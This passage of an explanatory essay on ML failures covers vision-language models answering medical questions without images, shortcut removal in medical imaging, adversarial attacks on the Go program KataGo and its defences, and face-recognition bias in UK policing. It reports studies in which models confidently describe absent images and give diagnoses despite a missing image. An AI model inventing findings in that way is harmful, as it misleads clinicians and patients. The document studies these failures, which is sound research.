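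An equivalent test for race would use a group of patients in which the disease was equally common across races. If a network's accuracy dropped for these patients, that would be evidence that it had relied on race. Gichoya and colleagues' result is a good reason to run such tests, but not a substitute for them.

### Correct answers without the image

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which accept an image and a written question together. They can take a shortcut by ignoring the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on illustrated multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9 per cent with the images and 67.6 per cent without them on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 86.6 and 82.9 per cent on questions from *JAMA*.

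These figures alone don't prove that anything is wrong, because each question includes a short case history, and a good doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from that. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent on them with the images and 37.7 per cent without, while guessing would score 20 per cent. An older model, GPT-4o, usually refused to answer without the images. A doctor would prefer that, but refusals count as errors, so the model scored only 3.4 per cent.

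Some of GPT-5's success without images came from the answer options. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its score without the image fell to 20 per cent. With the image, the same change raised its score to 90.9 per cent, because the wrong options had become easier to rule out.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images from six standard tests, three of them medical or biological. The models often gave no sign that the images were missing. In a related test, models confidently described visual details of absent images more than 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to make diagnoses from medical images that didn't exist, its answers were skewed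 towards disease and included heart attacks and melanoma.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a large chest X-ray test. On the test's held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. This is strong evidence against the test, because the wording of the questions evidently gives away many answers. It is weaker evidence about the larger models, which may have used the images even where they didn't need to. The researchers say they are not claiming that models never use images.

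Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a test by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without seeing the image. This reduced one medical test from 2,000 questions to 514, and the score of GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, fell from 65.5 to 41.1 per cent. The fall probably overstates how much the model relied on text, because the cleaning keeps only questions that the model got wrong from the text alone, and the same wrong guess may still mislead it when it sees the image. On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent after cleaning, which is worse than random guessing. They recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

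Swapping images is more informative than removing them, because the model still receives an ordinary X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, once so that the correct answer stayed the same and once so that it reversed. A system that reads the X-ray should change its answer only when the correct answer reverses.

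The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, so no swap affected it. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 14 per cent of its correct answers when the right answer stayed the same and 15 per cent when it reversed, so its changes had little to do with the disease. Gemma-4-26B did better, changing 22 per cent in the first case and 54 per cent in the second. It used the image, but it kept nearly half of its correct answers after they had become wrong. Two other vision-language models and a system that received only the image behaved similarly.

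The ordinary accuracy figures did not show these differences. A language model that received only the questions scored 55.3 per cent overall, more than LLaVA-Med-7B or Mistral. It scored 91.8 per cent on one group of questions because it nearly always answered yes and every finding it was asked about was present. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, and the systems scored between 50 and 73. All eight systems have freely available parameters, and the strongest commercial models may use images better. In *IMCBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations about skin conditions, removing the image affected Claude Opus 4.6 more than weaker models, which suggests it had relied on the image more.

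Models that give a diagnosis without an image are dangerous because image uploads sometimes fail. *Hearsay* found that when the image was missing, three leading models gave diagnoses that varied with the demographic details in the question. Sometimes a model filled in the diagnosis field even though its explanation included a warning that there was no image. Software that copied only the diagnosis field to a patient's record would omit this warning.

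*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training a model to refuse when the image is blank or does not match the question. In one example, the model described an aorta in a blank image before this training and declined to answer after it. The researchers also count false abstentions, which are refusals when the image is the right one. Without that count, a low rate of invented findings means little, because a model that refused every question would never invent a finding.

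### Removing a known shortcut

If researchers know what the shortcut is, they can try to train a model not to use it. Müller and Berens compared methods for doing this under severe conditions. In one experiment, the task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They chose a training set in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95 per cent of cases, then tested the network on the collection's standard test set and on a set in which this relation was reversed. In another experiment, the task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial distortion of the image.

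The simplest method is rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often during training. Other methods change what the network learns. The network first turns an image into a short list of numbers, and Müller and Berens divide that list into a part z₁ for the disease and a part z₂ for the shortcut. Training then minimises

classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

Here D measures how much one part reveals about the other, and λ determines how heavily that counts. D can be the distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are statistically independent, or an estimate of mutual information, which a second network has to learn. Adversarial training instead uses a single list of numbers and penalises it whenever another classifier can recover the shortcut from it. The AUCs and training times included:

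| Method | X-rays, standard test | X-rays, reversed | Minutes | Retina, reversed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 6 | 0.74 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 19 | 0.93 | 11 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 14 | 0.88 | 11 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3 | 0.98 | 10 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 | 0.97 | 76 |

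Without any countermeasure, the X-ray network did slightly worse than guessing when the relation was reversed. Rebalancing recovered most of the loss and added little or no training time. Adding distance correlation to rebalancing made little difference for the X-rays but helped with the retinal images. Mutual information worked about as well as that combination but took many times as much computation. The correlation in these tests was extreme, and the methods generally helped less when it was weaker.

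The benchmark also supports the distinction between detecting a feature and relying on it. In a third experiment, networks classified handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut. A network trained with one combination of countermeasures kept the information about thickness but made little use of it. The researchers could recover thickness from its z₁ 98 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the network with no countermeasure. Yet when they reversed the relation between thickness and digit, the network with countermeasures scored 0.97, while the one without fell to 0.88.

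Preparing the data is a larger burden, because somebody has to identify the shortcut in advance and label every training image for it. Rebalancing also needs some examples of the rare combinations. In the COVID-19 collection, nearly all the positive cases came from one source, so there would have been few such examples to repeat. Müller and Berens tested only one known shortcut at a time, and they cite DeGrave and colleagues' warning that a network prevented from using one shortcut may use another, as the networks in the knee study did.

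Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers for *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (2024) and concluded that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. Some diagnostic systems have since helped doctors in clinical trials, but a model whose builders publish only its accuracy on held-out images could be relying on features of the lungs, on marks left by the scanner, or on both.

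## Go programs that beat professionals and lose to a simple attack

Go is the hardest case for the view that unwanted behaviour comes from a wrong objective. A high game score may not mean winning the race, and a patient's bills may not reflect her needs, but the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. Programs that train to win at Go therefore train on what their designers want, yet they can still lose in ways that a beginner would avoid.

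The best-known loss is AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol, on 13 March 2016. At move 78 Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, and AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent at move 79, and that the estimate fell only around move 87. AlphaGo therefore chose several moves using a badly mistaken evaluation. After the estimate fell, it made moves that professionals considered plainly weak, and it eventually resigned. The weak moves probably have the same cause as its half-point wins. Because its objective ignored the margin, it may have chosen moves that could work only if Lee overlooked an obvious reply.

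One loss in five games is weak evidence of anything more than an ordinary mistake. Lee found his move during the game, and nobody showed that he could reproduce the failure at will. A few years later, researchers found a way to make a much stronger program fail repeatedly.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes its stones.

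Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program that anyone could download. Its single neural network does the work of AlphaGo's policy and value networks, giving a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead by adding positions to a tree, one at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move c with the highest value of

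V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) ÷ (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimate over the positions already explored after c, P(c) is the network's probability for c, n(c) is the number of positions explored after c, and N is the total number explored so far, including the current position. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has explored less. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same rule from the opponent's side. KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

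An invented example shows how the network guides the search. Let α = 1 and N = 101, so the square root is 10. Move A has V = 0.60, P = 0.5 and 80 positions explored, which gives 0.60 + 5 ÷ 81 = 0.66. Move B has V = 0.50, P = 0.3 and 20 positions explored, which gives 0.50 + 3 ÷ 21 = 0.64. Move C is unexplored and has P = 0.001. KataGo gives an unexplored move a value slightly below the average so far, here 0.58, so C gets at most 0.59. The search will keep exploring A and B for some time, even if C is the only move that saves the game.

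KataGo learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Training adjusted its network so that its move probabilities matched the results of its search and its estimates of the outcome matched the actual results. This method can leave weaknesses in place, because a real program can examine only a tiny fraction of possible games and its opponent in training has the same blind spots. There was still some reason to hope that self-play would remove them, since a player that exploits every mistake it can find is constantly practising against itself. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

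### Training an opponent for one purpose

Wang and colleagues looked for those blind spots by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

1. They froze KataGo, so that its parameters no longer changed. They could run its network on any position but did not use the parameters themselves.
2. They started the adversary as a much smaller network with random parameters and had it play against the frozen KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
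3. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
4. A random player learns little from a very strong one, so the adversary began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After that, the researchers gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

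The researchers wanted an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to people KataGo would beat easily, since that would show it was exploiting a particular weakness. They would not have counted training a stronger Go player as a successful attack.

### The passing attack and the scoring rules

The adversary's first successful strategy was to take one corner of the board, scatter stones through the rest, and let KataGo dominate everything outside the corner. KataGo then passed, as players do when they see nothing left to gain. The adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

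The result depended on the scoring rules. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple set written for computers, all stones on the board at the end count as alive. KataGo's large area contained enemy stones, so it did not count as KataGo's territory. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily. Some Go players objected that KataGo had passed sensibly and lost on a technicality.

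Wang and colleagues reply that these were KataGo's own rules. KataGo had trained on several rule sets, most often this one. The program receives the current rules as an input, and the researchers had turned off its optional features for human-style scoring. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won only three, although its network estimated after its last move that it was more than 99.5 per cent likely to win, by an average of 134.5 points.

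The reply is correct about the objective, since KataGo lost under the rules in force. But the attack would have mattered little in serious play, because it stopped working once KataGo searched with at least 32 visits per move. It was also easy to block. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside permanently safe territory, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

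The patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass eventually has to play there. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat the patched KataGo but not the original.

### Capturing a ring of stones

When Wang and colleagues repeated their training against the patched program, they got an adversary that wins by capturing stones during play. It targets a cyclic group, which is a group of KataGo's stones connected in a loop. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a game in which the adversary used this attack.

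1. The adversary played poorly from the start, and by move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning had passed 90 per cent.
2. From move 20, the adversary built a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones formed a ring.
3. From move 74, the adversary gradually surrounded the ring from outside, using the "dead" stones inside as part of the trap.
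4. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move. It played elsewhere, lost the ring and could not recover.

For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for a few months might have found the moves to prevent the capture.

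This attack answers the objection about scoring. The ring leaves the board before anyone counts points, so the loss is the same whether people or a computer do the counting. It also worked on KataGo without the passing patch:

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
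| 1,000,000 | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Off | 50 | 72% |

The rows with search matter most, because without search this version of KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes the best humans somewhere above 128 visits. Ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits throughout.

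Training the adversary took an estimated 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), less than 14 per cent of the estimated minimum of 15,881 for KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, won 94 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu. These tests were flawed because the adversary used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. The researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, since the adversary's tricks carried over poorly even between versions of KataGo.

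### Why the ring goes unnoticed

Cyclic groups are rare in ordinary play, so KataGo's training included few of them. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network passes information from each stone to its neighbours, and that in a ring nothing marks when the information has returned to its start. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

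To test whether the ring shape caused the error, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, taken from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. The change moved the score by at most one point and didn't affect the winner, the best next moves, or any group's liberties or fate. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference stood out in a few channels, or sets of related values, in the 26th layer. This is good evidence that the ring triggers the error. It doesn't prove Wu's account of the miscounting, and the researchers say the fault may begin in an earlier layer.

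The same error explains why search gives only partial protection. Search corrects a wrong estimate if it reaches positions where the truth is obvious, such as the capture itself. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win at 1,600 visits. But an adversary that trains against deeper search learns to set longer traps. In a sample of games against KataGo at low search, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape. The average rose to 8.4 moves when a more fully trained adversary played KataGo at ten million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, it failed to find a saving move even with a billion visits.

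### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and this adversary loses to novices.

People could use the attack against other programs more effectively than the adversary could. Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then played it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot then available on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have since used the attack on several more programs. These wins show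 that the adversary had not merely memorised a sequence of moves that one frozen network always answered wrongly.

### Three attempts at a defence

The weakness was easy to describe, and Wu began training KataGo against it in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well this worked and tried two defences of their own. In each case they trained a new adversary against the defended program, because a real attacker could do the same. The main results, with figures for computation from the full version, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), were:

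| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
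| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The undefended row gives 10 per cent where Wang and colleagues gave 14, because the later estimate of the computation behind KataGo is higher.

Wu chose positions by hand in which a cyclic attack was under way and had KataGo start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from them, later raising the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This stopped the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo, even at 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won nearly half its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by capturing a ring in a slightly different way.

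Tseng and colleagues then attacked later networks. One of their adversaries used a "gift" attack, which exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. It prepares a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary uses the delay to revive a dead group. KataGo's network receives an input that marks forbidden moves, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which the researchers judge that network to be superhuman, but it worked less well against deeper search.

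In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, and it beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. They tested no newer KataGo network, so their results don't show whether later ones still lose. Every defended network they attacked lost to a newly trained adversary, though less often than the undefended network did with the same amount of search.

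**Repeated adversarial training.** Hand-picking positions takes expert time and covers only known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While KataGo was training, it played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

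KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against each adversary it had met. The final adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had never met the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent at 512 visits after training with about 5 per cent of the defended program's computation. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence gave some protection against attacks trained with little computation. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, as the original version beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits.

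All the adversaries from the nine rounds attacked rings. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend the next ring after understanding why one is in danger. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring instead. Tseng and colleagues found that the attacking half of the procedure took 18 times as much computation as the defending half. They conclude that training on enough different attacks might make a program safe, and that researchers need ways of finding them that take less computation.

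KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably all use convolutional networks, whose pattern detectors each cover a small area. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays as well as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

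An adversary retrained against the transformer won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Even the original adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits. The shared weakness therefore can't come from convolution alone. The result is weaker evidence of how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the adversary for more than four times that, mostly during the earlier attack on KataGo.

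Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between the two designs. They had the original cyclic adversary play from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat a plain convolutional network in 70.44 per cent of games and the mixed network in 23.91 per cent. The mixed network evidently evaluates rings better, but nobody had trained an adversary against it. Training KataGo on hand-made positions had also worked well until somebody trained a new adversary against that version.

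Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the sole cause and consider self-play a likely one, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore strange positions. But Ju and colleagues trained both their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings. Strong human players rarely build rings either, so the cause may be that such positions are scarce in the training games, whoever plays them. Whether this is a failure of learning or of specification is a separate question, discussed later.

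### Whether the programs were ever superhuman

Some people draw a different conclusion from the attacks, as in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". On this view, a program that loses to an amateur's trick was never better than people at Go. It was only strong against opponents who played normally, so its loss is not surprising.

The evidence of strength against normal opponents is considerable. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and the first published version of KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo at equal search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo they attacked, at 512 visits, has an Elo rating of about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. Elo ratings turn a difference of d points into an expected score of

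1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 600 points means winning about 97 games in 100.

The researchers made this estimate by chaining together results between programs, not from a long match between that version of KataGo and the top professional. They acknowledge that this method assumes transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The attack violates that assumption. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary, so no single scale of strength can represent all three results. The ratings are still useful for players whose style resembles that of the rated games, but they can't be used to predict results against an opponent who looks for rings.

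Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. In their thought experiment, an all-knowing observer can stop the program at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of its decisions. The program meets the standard if the person, without hindsight, could never consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. None of the Go programs they tested meets it, even when the person is an amateur. An amateur could counter a cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring was lost, and the gift attack by declining to give the stones away.

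A defender of the programs could fairly call this standard harsh, because the observer chooses the moment and the person never has to notice the danger herself. A frozen program is also at a disadvantage because it repeats the same error for as long as an attacker practises against it, whereas a professional who had lost one ring would watch for the next. An attacker who could train for a million games against a professional who didn't learn from them might well find an exploitable habit. Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo must have weak spots, since no computer can play perfectly.

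But people couldn't easily correct an unavoidable imperfection either. The attacks exploit errors that amateurs can see, in programs whose judgement professionals otherwise trust. Additional search and nearly a year and a half of targeted training reduced the errors without removing them. It is still reasonable to call the programs superhuman if the word refers to their results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. A professional who uses KataGo to study her own games can mostly rely on it in that sense, but someone who bet money on it against all comers could lose it to an amateur who had learned the cyclic attack.

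## The view that the accuracy figure and its use are at fault: face recognition

The third view of unwanted behaviour is that the fault lies in the accuracy figure and in how institutions use it. A face-recognition system's accuracy figure summarises its results on one collection of faces at one setting, just as KataGo's rating summarises its results against the opponents it has met. The average error rate can be low even when the rate for one group of people is high. Institutions also decide which errors to count, how alike two faces must be before the software reports a match, and what happens to the person it picks out.

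Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) made the point about averages in *Gender Shades*. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics and regulators too often assume a system works and debate only whether its use is ethical. The researchers want officials to ask first whether the system does the job it was sold to do.

Hospitals that used cost in place of medical need also made an institutional choice, but they chose the wrong label. In face matching, the label is whether two photographs show the same person. That is what the police want to know, so any problems that still arise must have another cause.

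### Google Photos

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos, which sorts photographs by what they show, had filed pictures of him and a Black friend under "gorillas". Google apologised, and Yonatan Zunger, one of its engineers, wrote that the software had earlier labelled people of all races as dogs.

An ordinary error count gives those two mistakes equal weight, since each is one wrong label. But one is worse for the people in the photographs, because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries. Training that penalises every wrong label equally does nothing to make the worse mistake rarer than the other. To make it rarer, a designer would have to penalise it more heavily or test for it separately before release.

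Google dealt with the problem by removing the label. *Wired* reported in January 2018 that a search of Google Photos for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys returned nothing, although the program could find many other animals. The change prevented the insult but was no evidence that the model had become better at recognising Black people. The training data may also have been at fault. In 2023 *The New York Times* cited two former Google employees who said the company had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people.

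### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. The products did not identify individuals, so the study doesn't show how often face recognition mistakes one person for another, although people often cite it as if it did.

The test set contained photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the members by sex and by lighter or darker skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3 per cent of all faces. It misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, 6.0 per cent of darker-skinned men, 1.7 per cent of lighter-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM's product misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

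The overall rate is an average weighted by each group's share of the test set, so it changes with the mix of faces even if the product stays the same. Suppose that out of every 100 faces, 4 belong to darker-skinned women, 16 to darker-skinned men, 20 to lighter-skinned women and 60 to lighter-skinned men. This is roughly the mix that Buolamwini and Gebru found in IJB-A, an existing collection of test photographs. Microsoft's overall error rate would then be

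0.04 × 20.8 + 0.16 × 6.0 + 0.20 × 1.7 + 0.60 × 0 = 2.1 per cent

The product would appear three times as accurate, and would still misclassify one darker-skinned woman in five.

After the separate figures were published, the companies released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini retested them in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 per cent for Microsoft and about 17 per cent for IBM. The fault in Microsoft's system could therefore largely be repaired, and the average had helped to hide it.

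### False matches between groups

Face recognition software is used for verification, which compares two photographs, such as a new one of a traveller and the one in her passport, and for identification, which compares one photograph with a database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested both uses in 2019, in the third part of its *Face Recognition Vendor Test*. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that *Gender Shades* prompted this work.

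NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The rate of false positives, in which software matches photographs of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. The rate of missed matches varied less, usually by a factor below 3. In verification, most algorithms produced more false positives for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from China did not produce more for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. In identification, Black American women had the highest false positive rates, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups.

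NIST's results therefore indicate that large differences were common but not inevitable, although people tend to quote these two claims separately. An institution that buys face-recognition software needs the figures for the algorithm and setting it will use.

### The UK's Police National Database

All 43 police forces in England and Wales, along with several other agencies, use the Police National Database to identify people from images. An officer submits a picture, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces among photographs that police took of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 19 million photographs and around 25,000 searches a month. The software is Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5.

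The Home Office commissioned a test of this software from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The results appeared on 4 December 2025 in the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, including some from acting agencies and some police cadets under 18. It added one photograph of each volunteer to a set of about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men.

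The laboratory first searched for people who were in the database. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches (99.91 per cent). A force that knew only this figure might reasonably think the software was almost perfect.

The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph taken out of the database. The right answer to these searches is nobody. Software that simply lists the most similar faces can never give that answer, so users set a threshold, a similarity score that a face must exceed to appear in the results. The measure of error is the false positive identification rate:

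FPIR(N, T) = (searches for absent people that return anyone scoring above T) ÷ (all searches for absent people)

N is the number of photographs in the database and T the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the rates were:

| Person searched for | False positive identification rate | False matches in 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 2.7% | 270 |
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
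| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The average of 270 is a poor guide for any of these groups. The figure for Black people also hides a large difference, since Black women had about 25 times the rate of Black men. Age mattered too, with a rate of 5.2 per cent for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over.

The white rate is very uncertain. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance might have moved it, is as large as the rate itself, and the rate probably rests on a single false match. The ratio of 550 to 4 is therefore imprecise, but the difference is not in serious doubt, because chance alone would produce one this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

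### Who appears in the results

The risk from a false match falls on somebody whose custody photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect, not on the person in the security-camera picture. The National Physical Laboratory found that most, though not all, of the people returned by mistake belonged to the same group as the person searched for, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for.

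To estimate this, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the mix of people police arrest, this time with a threshold of 0.7. Black women make up about 1 per cent of those arrested but were 9 per cent of the people at the top of the list in false matches. Asian men make up 7 per cent of those arrested and were 27 per cent of the false matches. White men make up 69 per cent of those arrested and were 29 per cent of the false matches.

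When the laboratory instead gave each group an equal share of the searches, Black women made up 37 per cent of the false matches. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias does. The qualification is fair because Black women's very high error rate applies to few real searches. But the algorithm still returned Black women about nine times as often as their share of arrests would suggest.

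### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which is based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher threshold, which reduced the bias significantly but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* puts both the announcement of the higher threshold and its reversal in November 2024.

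Nobody retrained the software at any point. The council changed one number, and in doing so changed how many missed suspects the police would accept to prevent one false match. The laboratory's rates show what such a choice involves. The table assumes 1,000 searches for people in the database and another 1,000 for people who are not in it:

| Threshold | Everyone: missed | Everyone: false matches | Black women: missed | Black women: false matches | White men: missed | White men: false matches |
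|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 6 | 99 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 95 | 0 |

Let m be the harm of missing someone and f the harm of a false match. The total harm at each threshold is then

m × (number missed) + f × (number of false matches)

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 adds 16 misses and prevents 25 false matches, so it reduces the total if f is more than 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64 times m. Raising it again to 0.90 adds 55 misses and prevents only 2 false matches, so f would have to be more than 27.5 times m. Someone who thinks a false match is about as bad as a miss should choose 0.85. The software cannot determine f and m, so whoever chooses the threshold is in effect choosing an objective for the whole procedure.

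The balance also differs between groups. The first increase prevents 87 false matches and adds 14 misses in searches for Black women, but prevents none and adds 18 misses in searches for white men. A force that searches mostly for white men may therefore see the higher threshold as almost entirely a loss, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

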